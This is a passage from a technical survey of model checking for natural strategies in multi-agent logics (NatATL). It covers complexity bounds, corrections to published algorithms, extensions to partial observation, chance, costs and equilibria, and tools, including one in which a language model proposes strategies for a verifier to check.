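A configuration determines everything that can happen next, so if a play returns to an earlier configuration, the coalition acts as it did before and the opponents have the same options. This limits how far along each play the algorithm has to search.

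Consider the goal p₁ U p₂. An outcome can violate it in two ways:

- It reaches a state where both p₁ and p₂ are false, without having satisfied p₂ before. Cutting out the part between two visits to the same configuration leaves a shorter path that also violates the goal. If any such path exists, there is therefore one that never repeats a configuration.
- It satisfies p₁ forever but never p₂. If a path does this for more steps than there are configurations, it must have repeated one, and the opponents can make the play go round that loop forever.

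Jamroga and colleagues count the configurations as follows. A strategy of size k has at most k expressions, each of length at most k. An expression of length ℓ has an NFA with at most 2ℓ states and thus a DFA with at most 2^(2ℓ) states. If |St| is the number of states in the model, the number of configurations is at most

|St| · (2^(2k))^k = |St| · 2^(2k²).

According to their lemma, paths of this length are enough to check any until or weak-until goal. For the soccer strategy, with seven model states and k = 11, the bound is about 5 × 10⁷³.

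This estimate treats each of the k expressions as having length k, although k limits their total length. A tighter count uses NFAs with one initial state and one state for each letter in the expression. The prefix `⊤*·`, which the size measure ignores, only adds a loop at the initial state. Each NFA has at most one more state than its expression has symbols. Since every expression has at least one symbol, all the NFAs together have at most 2k states. This gives at most |St| · 2^(2k) configurations, or about 29 million for the soccer strategy.

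### The published algorithm

For a given strategy, the 2019 algorithm searches for a single path that makes the coalition lose. For the goal p₁ U p₂, it repeats these steps:

1. If p₂ is true in the current state, stop and report that this path is not losing.
2. If p₁ is false there, stop and report a losing path.
3. Let each coalition member follow its first matching rule, and guess the opponents' actions.
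4. Move to the next state and update the automata.

If the search exceeds the length limit, it reports a losing path, because the play could then avoid p₂ forever. The strategy works if no sequence of guesses leads to a losing path.

For a fixed k, the algorithm tries all strategies of size at most k. Jamroga and colleagues count these strategies as they do without recall, but add the three constructors of regular expressions to the symbols, and the number is still polynomial in the size of the model. For the soccer model and k = 11, their formula gives about 4 × 10¹²⁷ strategies. Treating the rule list as one string of at most 11 symbols lowers the count to about 3 × 10²¹. The path limit is also polynomial for fixed k, so an NP solver can decide whether a given strategy has a losing path. The algorithm therefore runs in polynomial time with calls to an NP solver, which puts the problem in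 Δ₂P. Nested formulas stay in this class because the algorithm evaluates them from the inside out.

If k is part of the input, there are exponentially many strategies, and a losing path may be exponentially long. The algorithm therefore guesses a strategy and, instead of writing down the path, stores only the current configuration and a step counter. A counter up to 2^(2k²) needs only about 2k² bits. A nondeterministic algorithm with polynomial memory can be made deterministic with polynomial memory, so the problem is in PSPACE. As with memoryless natural strategies, this bound measures k by its value, not by its number of digits.

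### Why the 2017 search was too short

In 2017, Jamroga and colleagues searched only histories of |St| + 1 states. They argued that such a history must contain a loop, because some state of the model occurs twice. Losing paths would then always be short enough for an NP solver to find, even if k is part of the input. This gave much lower bounds than the 2019 article, which corrects them:

| Problem | 2017 | 2019 |
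|---|---|---|
| k fixed | in Δ₂P | in Δ₂P |
| k variable, one ability operator | in Σ₂P | in PSPACE |
| k variable, any formula | in Δ₃P | in PSPACE |

(The conclusion of the 2019 article still gives Δ₃P in its text, next to a table that gives PSPACE.)

The mistake is that a strategy with recall may act differently when the same state comes up again. Suppose the robot turns right only after it has been in a twice:

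1. (`⊤*·a·⊤*·a·⊤*·h`, right)
2. (`⊤*·h`, left)
3. (`⊤*`, wait)

From the hall, the robot always reaches b, but the fastest path, h a h a h b, is six states long. The building has four states, so the 2017 search checks paths only up to five states. It finds the history h a h a h and wrongly rejects the strategy for the goal of reaching b. For the goal of never entering b, it wrongly accepts the strategy.

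In this model, other strategies still lead to the right overall answer. That isn't always so. Suppose an opponent hides a ball in one of four cells in a row, and the player has these actions:

- "take" removes the ball if it is in cell 1;
- "swap 2", "swap 3" and "swap 4" exchange the contents of that cell and the one before it.

The cells have no labels, so the player's rules cannot refer to the ball's position. The player can still get the ball out with ten actions: take, swap 2, take, swap 3, swap 2, take, swap 4, swap 3, swap 2, take. Fewer actions are not enough, because the numbers of the cells where the ball might be add up to 10 at the start and each action reduces this sum by at most 1.

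A strategy with one rule for each of the ten steps and a default rule has size 121, so ⟨⟨player⟩⟩≤121 F out is true in the starting state. But the model has only six states (the start, four cells and "out"), so the 2017 search looks at histories of seven states. By then the player has acted only five times and, whatever the strategy, the ball may still be inside. The search therefore rejects every strategy and gives the wrong answer.

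The PSPACE proof in *Reasoning about Human-Friendly Strategies in Repeated Keyword Auctions* (2022) relies on the same mistaken assumption, that a play starts repeating once it returns to an earlier state of the model.

### Repairing the 2019 search

The 2019 lemma is correct, but the pseudo-code that uses it has several errors. One is that its length limit, 2^(2k²), omits the factor |St|, which the proof includes in the running time. Suppose an agent can only idle while the model moves through a chain of eleven states, ending at the goal. The strategy (`⊤*`, idle) has size 1 and always succeeds, but the limit for k = 1 is 4, so the search stops after five states and reports a losing path. Multiplying the limit by |St| raises it to 44, which is enough.

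The automata also have to read the starting state, q₀, before the first action. In the published version they have read nothing by then, so the attacker's first rule does not match in q₀. The attacker would follow its default rule and idle, which is not allowed in q₀.

A more serious problem is that the search uses NFAs and guesses a single run for each. A history matches an expression if at least one run accepts, so a run that doesn't accept proves nothing. Here is a small example. An agent starts in s₀, where "go" leads to s₁, and from there "go" leads to s₂. The action "stay" is always available and changes nothing. States s₀ and s₁ are labelled p, and the agent follows this strategy:

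1. (`⊤*·p`, go)
2. (`⊤*`, stay)

The agent should go twice and end in s₂. But the search can guess a run of the first rule's NFA that stays in the initial loop and never accepts. The agent then stays in s₀, and if the goal is to reach s₂, the search reports a losing path that the strategy does not allow.

If the goal is to avoid s₂, the search makes the opposite error and accepts a strategy that always loses. The accepting state of this NFA has no outgoing transitions, so a single run can accept only once. Whatever the search guesses, the agent goes at most once and never reaches s₂, so the search finds no losing path.

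To repair this, the search can store, for each NFA, the set of all states it could be in. A rule matches exactly when its NFA's set contains an accepting state. This is the subset construction done one step at a time, so the search never writes down a whole DFA. The sets take one bit per NFA state, or at most 2k bits in total. With this repair and the corrected limit, the algorithm works and still uses only polynomial memory, so the problem is indeed in PSPACE.

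In their 2025 paper on natural strategies with action costs, Aruta and colleagues build a DFA for each rule, which avoids the guessing problem. But their pseudo-code ignores paths that exceed the length limit instead of counting them as losing, so it accepts an agent that idles forever and never reaches its goal. For a goal φ U ψ, it also tests φ before ψ, so it rejects plays that reach ψ in a state where φ is false, which the until operator allows. Their proof describes a depth-first exploration in polynomial memory, but such an exploration has to store its current path, which can be exponentially long. Guessing one step at a time, as was done in 2019, avoids storing the path.

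### For fixed k, polynomial time is enough

The 2019 article and a 2026 table by Aruta and colleagues both give Δ₂P as the upper bound for a fixed k. The product allows a better bound, by an argument that appears in neither source.

Once a strategy is fixed, the coalition has no choices left, so the product is an ordinary graph in which every path is a possible outcome. If the model has m transitions, this graph has at most

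- |St| · 2^(2k) configurations and
- m · 2^(2k) transitions.

A CTL model checker can decide in linear time whether all paths from a configuration satisfy the goal, without guessing a losing path or calling an NP solver. The automata may have exponentially many possible input letters, one for each set of propositions, but only the labels that occur in the model matter, and there are at most |St| of these.

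One run of the CTL checker covers all starting states, because each has its own starting configuration in the product. The algorithm repeats this run for polynomially many strategies and for each ability operator in the formula. For a fixed k, model checking NatATL with recall is therefore in P, as it is without recall. If the formula is also fixed, nondeterministic logarithmic space is enough with or without recall.

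The Δ₂P bound is still correct, because P is contained in Δ₂P, but it cannot be tight unless P = NP. Checking strategies with recall still takes a lot of computation in practice. For k = 11, the factor 2^(2k) is about four million, and the number of candidate strategies also grows.

### Is the problem really as hard as PSPACE?

For variable k, Malvone lists NatATL with recall as PSPACE-complete and cites the 2019 article, but that article only proves that the problem is in PSPACE. The 2026 table also gives only this upper bound. The 2022 auction paper proves PSPACE-hardness for a logic that includes all LTL goals, which are PSPACE-hard to check even without any choice of strategy. Its proof therefore doesn't establish hardness for NatATL, where each ability operator has only one temporal operator.

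An obvious first attempt at a lower bound uses the *universality problem* for regular expressions, which is to decide whether an expression r matches every word. This problem is PSPACE-complete. Let an opponent produce any sequence of two letters, and give an agent this strategy:

1. (r, go)
2. (`⊤*`, idle)

If idling sets off an alarm and going does not, the strategy always avoids the alarm if and only if r matches every history. Checking a given strategy is therefore PSPACE-hard. But a NatATL formula requires only that some strategy works, and here the agent can use (`⊤*`, go), which has size 1.

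A proof needs a game in which the agent cannot avoid the hard computation. The following construction, which is not in any of the papers discussed here, gives such a game. It starts with a deterministic Turing machine that uses only s tape cells. Deciding whether such a machine accepts its input is PSPACE-complete. In the game, a writer must write out the machine's computation, and a checker looks for mistakes.

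- The writer adds one letter per step, and the label of each state shows the letter just written. The machine's configurations follow one another, each consisting of s letters and a separator #. The starting state is also labelled #.
- The model forces the writer to begin with the correct starting configuration.
- At any step, the checker may start a check. The model then remembers the latest letter and the next two, lets s − 1 more letters pass, and tests the one after that. This letter depends only on the three remembered ones, because they surround the same place in the previous configuration. If it is wrong, the writer loses.
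- The labels do not show whether a check is under way.
- The writer wins by writing a letter that contains the machine's accepting control state.

The model's size is polynomial in s and the size of the machine, because its states only have to store a few letters and a position. The writer sees only its own letters until it loses, so its strategy determines the whole sequence. If the sequence contains a mistake, then in one outcome the checker tests the first wrong letter. The writer can therefore win only if it produces the machine's true computation and the machine accepts.

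If the machine accepts, a short strategy is enough. It has one rule for each letter of the starting configuration, followed by one rule for each possible triple of letters x, y, z. The condition of a triple's rule is `⊤*·x·y·z` followed by s − 1 copies of `·⊤`, and its action writes the letter that the triple determines. The strategy's total size is polynomial in s and the size of the machine, even if the computation takes exponentially many steps.

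Let k be the size of this strategy. Then ⟨⟨writer⟩⟩≤k F accept is true if and only if the machine accepts. Model checking NatATL with recall is therefore PSPACE-hard for variable k, even for a single agent with a reachability goal. The repaired 2019 algorithm gives the matching upper bound, so the problem is PSPACE-complete and Malvone's table is correct. No new proof can establish the Σ₂P and Δ₃P bounds from 2017 unless PSPACE equals one of these classes.

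Without recall, the problem is Δ₂P-complete, so recall makes it harder when k is part of the input. This is because a short rule list can direct an exponentially long play without repetition.

### What if there is no size limit?

The 2017 paper ends by remarking that model checking becomes undecidable for natural strategies with recall if their size is unlimited, because these strategies are then equivalent to finite-state transducers. Vester proved undecidability for finite-memory strategies, but only for coalitions whose members observe different things, whereas the conditions in natural strategies refer to atomic propositions that all agents share.

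The method for common observation therefore applies. It uses a finite game on the sets of states the play could be in. If the coalition has a winning strategy in this game, a finite transducer that reads only labels can implement it, and every such transducer has an equivalent rule list.

Model checking without a size limit is therefore decidable, in exponential time. Jamroga and colleagues no longer make the undecidability claim in 2019.

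The sets can also settle cases where a search through k = 1, 2, 3 and so on would never end. For the bank robber, for example, the set {q₁, q₂} is enough to show that no rule list of any size guarantees access.

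## Do the results for natural strategies survive partial observation, chance, costs and rival goals?

Model checking ATL is undecidable when agents have perfect recall and see different things. *Natural Strategic Ability under Imperfect Information* (Jamroga, Malvone and Murano, 2019) shows that model checking NatATL remains decidable under the same conditions.

### Rules about what an agent knows

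An agent can't follow the rule (init, move) if it can't see whether init is true. Under partial observation, agent a's conditions are therefore Boolean combinations of statements Kₐφ, meaning "a knows φ". Kₐφ is true in a state q if φ is true in every state that a cannot tell apart from q, and φ may itself mention what other agents know. Such a condition has the same truth value in all states that look alike to a, so every rule list is uniform.

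In one example, two robots collect parts from belts A and B of a machine. Each robot can stay or move to the other belt, and a part that arrives at an unattended belt gets damaged. Both robots start at belt A, and only this state has the label init. Robot 1 sees which belt it is at but not where the other robot is. Robot 2 sees only whether they are at the same belt. They can prevent damage forever with these rules:

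- Robot 1: (⊤, stay)
- Robot 2: (K₂¬init, stay), (⊤, move)

At the start, robot 2 cannot rule out init, so it moves to belt B. From then on the robots are at different belts, so robot 2 knows that init is false and stays. The strategy has size 5, and no smaller one works. If robot 2 saw everything, it could use (init, move), (⊤, stay), for a total size of 3. It can't do this with its actual sensor, which doesn't distinguish the starting state from the state where both robots are at B.

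When strategies have recall, their conditions are regular expressions over knowledge statements. In the dark corridor, where the robot must turn left after a green lamp, the condition for turning left becomes `⊤*·K green·⊤`. The operator K depends only on the present observation, so the regular expression must encode anything the agent remembers.

A longer example has a rover crossing a maze with hostile creatures and occasional fog. It waits in fog, destroys any creature in front of it, steps forward if it knows there is no wall, and otherwise turns left once and then right until it finds an opening. Jamroga and colleagues give this strategy seven rules and a size of 101. Two of the rules only repeat the default action, and without them the size is 30. The strategy does not work in every maze, although they describe it as independent of the maze's shape. The rover turns only when it faces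 a wall, so it never enters a side passage off a straight corridor. If the exit is down such a passage, the rover goes back and forth forever.

### Which complexity results change?

For NatATL, none of them do.

| Logic | Full observation | Partial observation |
|---|---|---|
| ATL, memoryless | P-complete | Δ₂P-complete |
| ATL, perfect recall | P-complete | undecidable |
| NatATL without recall, k fixed | in P | in P |
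| NatATL without recall, k variable | Δ₂P-complete | Δ₂P-complete |
| NatATL with recall, k fixed | in P | in P |
| NatATL with recall, k variable | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The algorithms for full observation need only one extra step, finding the states where each knowledge statement is true. The lower bounds carry over because full observation is a special case, in which K p and p mean the same thing. The bound k only has to be slightly larger to fit the extra K symbols.

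For the two rows with recall, Jamroga and colleagues prove only membership in Δ₂P and PSPACE. The sharper entries follow from the product and the Turing machine game described for full observation. Jamroga and colleagues also conclude that "almost all" results carry over. The apparent exception was the PSPACE result in the last row, which they compared with the mistaken Δ₃P bound from 2017.

The problem stays decidable because the bound k leaves only finitely many rule lists. Each list has finitely many automata, so its product with the model is finite and an ordinary model checker can examine it. In ATL's undecidability proof, two agents have to simulate a Turing machine for as long as it runs, which may take more and more memory. With the bound, we only have to check whether some pair of rule lists within it can do this. Such a pair may not exist even if the machine never halts and the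 agents could succeed with perfect recall.

Without the limit on strategy size, the problem is undecidable again. If the labels describe what each agent observes, natural strategies of unlimited size can express every finite-memory strategy, and Vester's proof applies to finite-memory strategies. Under full observation, NatATL with recall is decidable even without a limit.

### Chance

In a stochastic model, a joint action fixes only the probabilities of the possible next states. *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2024) therefore attaches a probability threshold to each statement of ability. For example, a voter may have a strategy of size at most k that produces a verdict on a signature with probability at least 0.9, even though some of the voter's actions may fail. The bound k applies to each coalition member's strategy separately,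 not to the total size.

Each rule in a *deterministic* natural strategy gives one action, as before. In a *randomised* strategy, every rule except the last may instead give a probability distribution over actions. For example, the bank robber's rules cannot distinguish code 0 from code 1. A deterministic strategy cannot guarantee any positive probability of access, because the other agent may have chosen the code that the robber doesn't try. If the robber instead tries each code with probability 1/2, access is guaranteed with probability 1/2.

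These are the published bounds, which are the same with and without recall:

| Goals | Deterministic rules | Randomised rules |
|---|---|---|
| as in ATL | Δ₂P-complete | in EXPSPACE |
| as in ATL* | in 2NEXPTIME, 2EXPTIME-hard | in 3EXPSPACE |

EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with exponential memory, and 3EXPSPACE allows three stacked exponentials. 2NEXPTIME is the nondeterministic counterpart of 2EXPTIME.

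For deterministic rules, the algorithm guesses a strategy for the coalition. Fixing that strategy leaves a *Markov decision process*, in which only the opponents and chance influence what happens next. Standard methods compute the lowest probability of success in time polynomial in the size of this process. Jamroga spotted a problem in an earlier version of one of these proofs by Berthon and colleagues. In the corrected version, they claim membership in NP only for formulas without negation and give Δ₂P for the rest, although the conclusion still mentions NP-completeness.

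The Δ₂P result holds without recall. With recall and variable k, it fails unless PSPACE equals Δ₂P, because NatATL is already PSPACE-hard on models without chance, which are a special case. The proof assumes that the Markov decision process has polynomial size, but with recall the process includes the states of the rules' automata and can be exponentially large. Trying every rule list and solving each process takes exponential time, so the problem lies between PSPACE and EXPTIME. For ATL* goals, trying every list instead of guessing one lowers the upper bound from 2NEXPTIME to 2EXPTIME, which matches the lower bound.

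All these bounds assume that opponents can react to the exact state, as they can in NatATL. The published definition instead limits opponents to natural strategies of any size, which depend only on labels. With recall, this restriction would make model checking undecidable, because finding the opponents' best response would include a known undecidable problem about reaching a target under partial observation.

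### Probabilities as unknowns

An algorithm cannot try all randomised strategies, because even one rule has infinitely many possible distributions. But there are only finitely many lists of conditions, so the algorithm can take each list in turn, treat the probabilities as unknown real numbers, and check whether suitable values exist.

For the robber, let x be the probability of trying code 0. The robber gets access with probability x if the code is 0 and 1 − x if it is 1. A guarantee of at least d is therefore possible exactly if

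∃x (0 ≤ x ≤ 1 ∧ x ≥ d ∧ 1 − x ≥ d),

which is true for d ≤ 1/2.

Most models also contain loops, so the formula needs another unknown for the probability of success from each state. This probability depends on the probabilities of success from the next states, multiplied by the probabilities of the actions that lead there. Linear programming is not enough because the formula multiplies unknowns by each other. But the formula is a sentence about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparison and quantifiers, and algorithms exist that decide whether any such sentence is true.

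Berthon and colleagues adapt an encoding from a probabilistic version of Strategy Logic. The encoding has a variable for the probability that a strategy picks a given action in a given model state and automaton state. Constraints make these probabilities equal wherever the same rule applies. Deciding the resulting sentence takes exponential memory, which gives the EXPSPACE bound. For ATL* goals, the encoding also needs a deterministic automaton of doubly exponential size, which raises the bound to 3EXPSPACE.

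For ATL goals without recall, a better bound is possible. Once we fix the conditions and which actions get a positive probability, the sentence needs only "there exist" quantifiers. It states that there are probabilities for the rules and for success that meet the threshold whichever actions the opponents choose. Deciding such a sentence takes memory polynomial in its length, and without recall its length is polynomial, so the problem is in PSPACE. Berthon and colleagues do not make this argument. With recall, the sentence can be exponentially long, and the same argument gives EXPSPACE.

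### Bidding for advertisements

Strategy Logic can express equilibria because its formulas refer to strategies by name. *Reasoning about Human-Friendly Strategies in Repeated Keyword Auctions* combines it with natural strategies, partial observation and graded truth. Formulas have values from −1 (false) to 1 (true), so propositions can stand for amounts such as prices. Conjunction takes the smaller value, disjunction the larger, and negation changes the sign. The quantifier ∃s≤k gives the best value that any natural strategy of size at most k can achieve.

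The application is the auction that search engines run to place advertisements. The highest bidder gets the top slot, the next gets the second, and so on. Each winner pays the bid just below their own for every click. An advertiser who values a click at v gains θₛ(v − pₛ) from slot s, where θₛ is the slot's click rate and pₛ is its price per click. The auction repeats at every search, and advertisers see the prices and who got which slot, but not how much the others value a click.

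In *balanced bidding*, the advertiser picks the slot with the highest gain at current prices. It then bids the amount b at which it would be equally happy to win the slot above at price b:

θₛ(v − pₛ) = θₛ₋₁(v − b).

Suppose the click rates are 0.2 and 0.1, the advertiser values a click at 0.8, and it wants the second slot, which costs 0.2. The left side is 0.06, so the bid is 0.5.

If there are two slots and every advertiser uses balanced bidding, prices and slot assignments eventually settle at those of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, a standard design in which truthful bidding is optimal. With three or more slots, bids may cycle forever. In a restricted version of balanced bidding, where advertisers never aim higher than their current slot, bids always settle, but an advertiser may miss a better slot that it could have had in the next round.

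Advertisers with recall can combine the two. They use balanced bidding, but switch to the restricted version whenever the current prices and slots have occurred before. There are finitely many combinations, so eventually every combination is a repeat and the bids settle.

This strategy has the form of a natural one, but it isn't small. A regular expression can match "the same prices as before" only by naming the prices, so every combination needs its own rules. With three slots and prices from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, there are more than a million combinations of prices alone. No person could follow such a list, and even an advertiser's software might struggle with it.

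Model checking this logic is PSPACE-complete with or without recall, if k is part of the input and measured by its value. Model checking Strategy Logic with unrestricted perfect-recall strategies is non-elementary even under full observation. The published proof of PSPACE membership has the gap already described for strategies with recall. It can be repaired as for NatATL, by following the play through the product and counting its steps in binary.

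### Budgets and degrees of truth

The size of a rule list does not reflect what its actions cost. Aruta and colleagues introduced HumanATL[F], a logic in which each agent has a budget that it cannot refill, and each action costs the agent a fixed whole number of units. An ability formula has two bounds, k for the size of the strategy and b for the total cost of its actions.

Truth is graded here too, but from 0 to 1, and negation turns x into 1 − x. A strategy's value is the value of its worst outcome, and an ability formula's value is the best that any permitted strategy can achieve. Suppose a drone must stay safe until it arrives. If its lowest safety on the way is 0.8 and it arrives to degree 0.9, that outcome has value 0.8. If another outcome of the same strategy has value 0.6, the strategy guarantees only 0.6.

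The complexity bounds are the same as for NatATL. Without recall, model checking is in P if k and b are fixed, and Δ₂P-complete if both vary. With a single ability operator, it is NP-complete. With recall, it is in PSPACE. It is also PSPACE-hard, and therefore PSPACE-complete, because NatATL is the special case in which all costs are zero and all degrees are 0 or 1. A configuration now also contains each coalition member's remaining budget. A budget of r multiplies the number of configurations by r + 1, but takes only about log r bits to store.

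Aruta and colleagues test the logic on a drone that must carry an object to a rescue zone while a hostile drone pursues it. The drones move on a grid with four positions along each axis. Moving right costs 3 units, ascending costs 2 and idling costs 1. The carrier has a budget of 5 and must stay at least 0.5 away from the pursuer until it is safe. The tool returns this strategy:

1. (¬(dist < 0.5), right)
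2. (⊤, ascend)

The accompanying text reverses the first rule, saying that the carrier moves right when the pursuer is too close. But in either version, the same rule applies for as long as the carrier keeps its distance, so the carrier can only move right or only ascend. The described route needs one move of each kind, for a total cost of 5, so the carrier would have to let the pursuer come too close to complete it.

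The experiment also departs from the logic's definitions in three ways:

- It treats k = 2 as a limit of two rules, although the conditions have at least three symbols in total.
- The tool adds up the costs of the actions in the rule list before it examines any path. Moving right ten times should cost 30 units, but the rule contributes only 3 to this sum.
- The pursuer follows a fixed rule, so the result does not show that the carrier can succeed against every pursuer.

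The tool counts a formula as true only if its degree is exactly 1, and with recall it checks only five steps ahead. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how the logic would work for real drones, although these limits don't affect the complexity results.

### Agents with their own goals

So far, everyone outside the coalition has counted as an opponent. In many systems, agents have their own goals, which may or may not conflict. In the second half of their 2019 article on natural strategies, Jamroga and colleagues give each agent an LTL goal and study two concepts from game theory.

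A coalition *surely wins* under bound k if it has a natural strategy of size at most k whose outcomes all satisfy every member's goal. This is the same as enforcing the conjunction of their goals.

In a *Nash equilibrium* under bound k, no agent whose goal fails could achieve it by changing only its own strategy to another of size at most k. In a gossip protocol, for example, two agents alternate between providing a service and passing on messages, and each wants to pass on messages infinitely often. If both switch to passing on messages whenever they can, both goals are met, so their strategies form an equilibrium.

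The bound also applies to deviations, so a larger k can destroy an equilibrium. Take the robot that starts in the hall and wants to visit both rooms. With recall and k = 2, always going left is a best response even though it fails, because every strategy of that size makes the same turn each time. With k = 3, the robot can do better:

1. (`⊤`, left)
2. (`⊤*·h`, right)
3. (`⊤*`, wait)

Aruta, Improta and colleagues, in *Theory and Practice of Natural Strategy Checking in Concurrent Games*, extend these problems to partial observation, for strategies without recall:

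| Question | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Does a given coalition surely win? | PSPACE |
| Is a given set of strategies an equilibrium? | coNP |
| Is there an equilibrium? | Σ₂P |
| Does a given agent achieve its goal in some equilibrium? | Σ₂P |
| Does it do so in every equilibrium? | Π₂P |

Here coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short certificates, and Π₂P relates to Σ₂P as coNP does to NP. The equilibrium questions are relatively easy because only one path is possible once every agent has a strategy. Without recall, this path starts repeating after at most as many steps as the model has states, and checking an LTL formula on it takes polynomial time. One successful deviation is enough to show that a set of strategies is not an equilibrium. Finding an equilibrium adds a "there exists" in front of "for all deviations", which gives Σ₂P. The question of surely winning is harder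 because the opponents still have choices, so the algorithm has to check an LTL goal on many paths.

For natural strategies with recall, Jamroga and colleagues give an upper bound of EXPSPACE, compared with 2EXPTIME for unrestricted strategies. These bounds alone do not prove that natural strategies make the problem easier, because nobody has proved that the two classes differ. EXPSPACE is known to be contained in 2EXPTIME, since a machine with exponential memory has at most doubly exponentially many configurations.

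For surely winning, a tighter analysis does prove that restricting agents to natural strategies makes the problem easier. An algorithm can go through the rule lists one at a time and search the product with the LTL automaton for an outcome that violates the goal. Both the product and the automaton may be exponentially large, but the search only stores its current position and a binary counter. Surely winning with natural strategies is therefore in PSPACE even with recall, if k is measured by its value. PSPACE is strictly smaller than EXPSPACE, and therefore than 2EXPTIME, for which the unrestricted problem is complete. The same method puts the equilibrium questions with recall in PSPACE, since it can follow the single remaining path step by step and try each deviation in turn.

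## How large are the problems that NatATL tools can solve?

The number of possible rule lists grows exponentially with the bound k, so the size of the problems a NatATL tool can solve in practice depends mainly on how it searches for a winning list.

### Trying every rule list

*A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability* (Aruta, Malvone and Murano, 2024) presented the first NatATL tool, a module for the open-source model checker VITAMIN. Its input is a formula and a text file with the model's transition matrix, which has a row and a column for every state. For strategies without recall, the module implements the known algorithm, which prunes the model to fit each combination of rule lists in turn and runs a CTL model checker on the result.

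The module tries the smallest strategies first and moves to larger ones only if those fail. In the tests, the winning strategies it found were usually small. It takes much longer to establish that no strategy within the bound wins, because the module has to try them all.

Aruta and colleagues recommend a bound k of at most 10 for a single agent and less for larger coalitions. They add that people would struggle to keep track of more than ten rules. But k limits the number of symbols in a strategy, not the number of rules, and their own example of a natural strategy, a list of three rules for buying coffee from a machine, exceeds the limit with a size of 13.

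Their estimate of the search time also leaves out the conditions. For n agents with m actions each, the estimate is proportional to n · mᵏ · k + 2ⁿ, which is about 5,000 for the ticket machine with one customer, four actions and k = 5. But even if every condition is a single symbol, there are 640,000 lists of five rules (5⁴ choices for the first four conditions times 4⁵ for the actions).

To test the module, they compared its answers with those of VITAMIN's ATL checker in nearly a thousand runs. They concluded that it works correctly, reasoning that NatATL and ATL agree once k is large enough, but that isn't true of every model. Under ATL, the bank robber can get access, but no natural strategy of any size guarantees it, so a NatATL checker that agreed with ATL there would be wrong. The comparison can reliably expose only one kind of error, a "yes" where ATL gives "no".

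*S4H* (Aruta, Malvone and Murano, 2025) presents a successor to the module. The paper plots running times for models with up to 1,000 states, measured on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. For strategies without recall, three agents and formulas that the coalition cannot enforce, the time axis extends to 4,000 seconds, or just over an hour. The 2024 paper mentions steady response times even for millions of states, which is hard to reconcile with the input format, because a matrix for one million states has 10¹² entries and would fill at least a terabyte.

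An ATL check can avoid some of the slow cases. If a coalition cannot enforce a goal with any strategy, it cannot do so with a natural one, so the tool can return "no" without generating any rule lists. In the S4H tests, this cut the time on such formulas by up to 90%. But if a winning strategy exists and is larger than k, as for the ticket machine with k = 4, the tool still has to try every list.

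In *Development of Natural Strategies in Strategic Logics*, Aruta, Malvone and Murano describe early work on a similar module for Strategy Logic with natural strategies. The module handles formulas with a single goal and no alternation between "there exists" and "for all". One design regenerates the opponents' strategies for each coalition strategy. The other is faster but needs more memory, because it stores every pruned model for reuse.

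### Finding a strategy first and shortening it afterwards

The tool in *NatSTV* (Kamiński, Kurpiewski and Jamroga, 2025) instead looks for any strategy that works, writes it as a rule list and then shortens the list.

The models are different too. Each agent is a separate module with its own states and transitions, and the agents do not all move at once. Some transitions belong to several modules and happen only if all the agents involved take part. An agent sees only the state of its own module, so its rules may mention only that module's propositions.

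NatSTV builds a strategy by depth-first search from the starting state. Whenever it adds an action, it checks that the action is consistent with earlier choices, since an agent must act the same way whenever its own module is in the same state. It then turns the finished strategy into Boolean conditions and removes redundant parts.

Kamiński and colleagues call this method sound but incomplete. If NatSTV finds a strategy of size k, the NatATL formula is true for the bound k and every larger bound. The formula may also be true for smaller bounds, because the search can miss smaller strategies. If NatSTV finds no strategy within a given bound, it is still unknown whether the formula is true for that bound.

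One benchmark is an election with two candidates and a coercer, who may punish voters after they have decided whether to reveal their votes. The table shows times in seconds for two of the goals. The coercer wants to punish a particular voter whenever that voter has chosen the second candidate, and a voter wants to choose the second candidate without the coercer finding out.

| Voters | Building the model | Coercer: time | Coercer: size | Voter: time | Voter: size |
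|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | under 0.01 | 26 | under 0.01 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.05 | under 0.01 | 131 | under 0.01 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 512 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 4 | 5.89 | 5.48 | 1,831 | 0.05 | 3 |
| 5 | 254.98 | out of memory | – | 12.68 | 3 |
| 6 | over two hours | – | – | – | – |

The voter's strategy has two rules: they vote for the second candidate if they haven't yet, and otherwise they don't show the coercer their vote. This works for any number of other voters. The coercer's strategy grows quickly with the number of voters because it depends on which voter the coercer is dealing with. For four voters, shortening reduces it from 18,043 symbols to 1,831, still far more than a person could follow.

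NatSTV avoids searching through all rule lists up to such sizes, which would be infeasible. Its main difficulty is building the model, because it stores every state explicitly. The second benchmark, based on the vVote system from the 2014 election in Victoria, Australia, shows this even more clearly. With four voters, building the model took almost nine minutes. The tool then needed only 22 seconds to find a strategy of size 124 by which a voter can check her vote on the public bulletin board. With five voters, it could not build the model within two hours.

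In *PSTV*, Kamiński, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2026) extended the same family of tools to probabilistic models. PSTV does not use natural strategies, but it can check, for example, whether a voter has a strategy that succeeds with probability at least 0.4.

### Letting a language model propose strategies

In June 2026, Aruta and colleagues replaced VITAMIN's exhaustive search with proposals from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The prompt contains the game structure, the coalition, the bound k and the goal, and asks for a rule list without recall, written in a fixed format. VITAMIN checks that the list is legal and no larger than k, prunes the game structure accordingly and tests whether the goal holds. If the list fails although the ATL formula is true, the language model gets an explanation and can try again. The system accepts only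 strategies that pass VITAMIN's check, so a bad proposal cannot lead to a wrong "yes".

No dataset existed for this task, so a new one was built with 4,211 instances. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, suggested scenarios such as access control and traffic management. Five experts selected the suitable ones and wrote the initial models by hand. Automatic changes, such as renaming actions, redirecting transitions or lowering the bound, then produced more models from these. A further round added variants of underrepresented cases, especially those where the coalition can succeed.

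The split between development and test data keeps all variants of a model together, so the designers could not tune the prompt on near-copies of test instances. But the test data can contain many variants of one model, so its instances are not independent.

On 1,411 instances, the system had 41 false positives and 72 false negatives, for an accuracy of 92%. This excludes another 51 instances on which the language model reached its 8,192-token limit and produced incomplete output. If these counted as failures, the accuracy would be 89%.

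The labels do not have their usual meanings:

| Language model's final output | Result of the check | Label |
|---|---|---|
| a strategy | VITAMIN accepts it | true positive |
| a strategy | VITAMIN rejects it | false positive |
| no strategy | the ATL formula is false | true negative |
| no strategy | the ATL formula is true | false negative |

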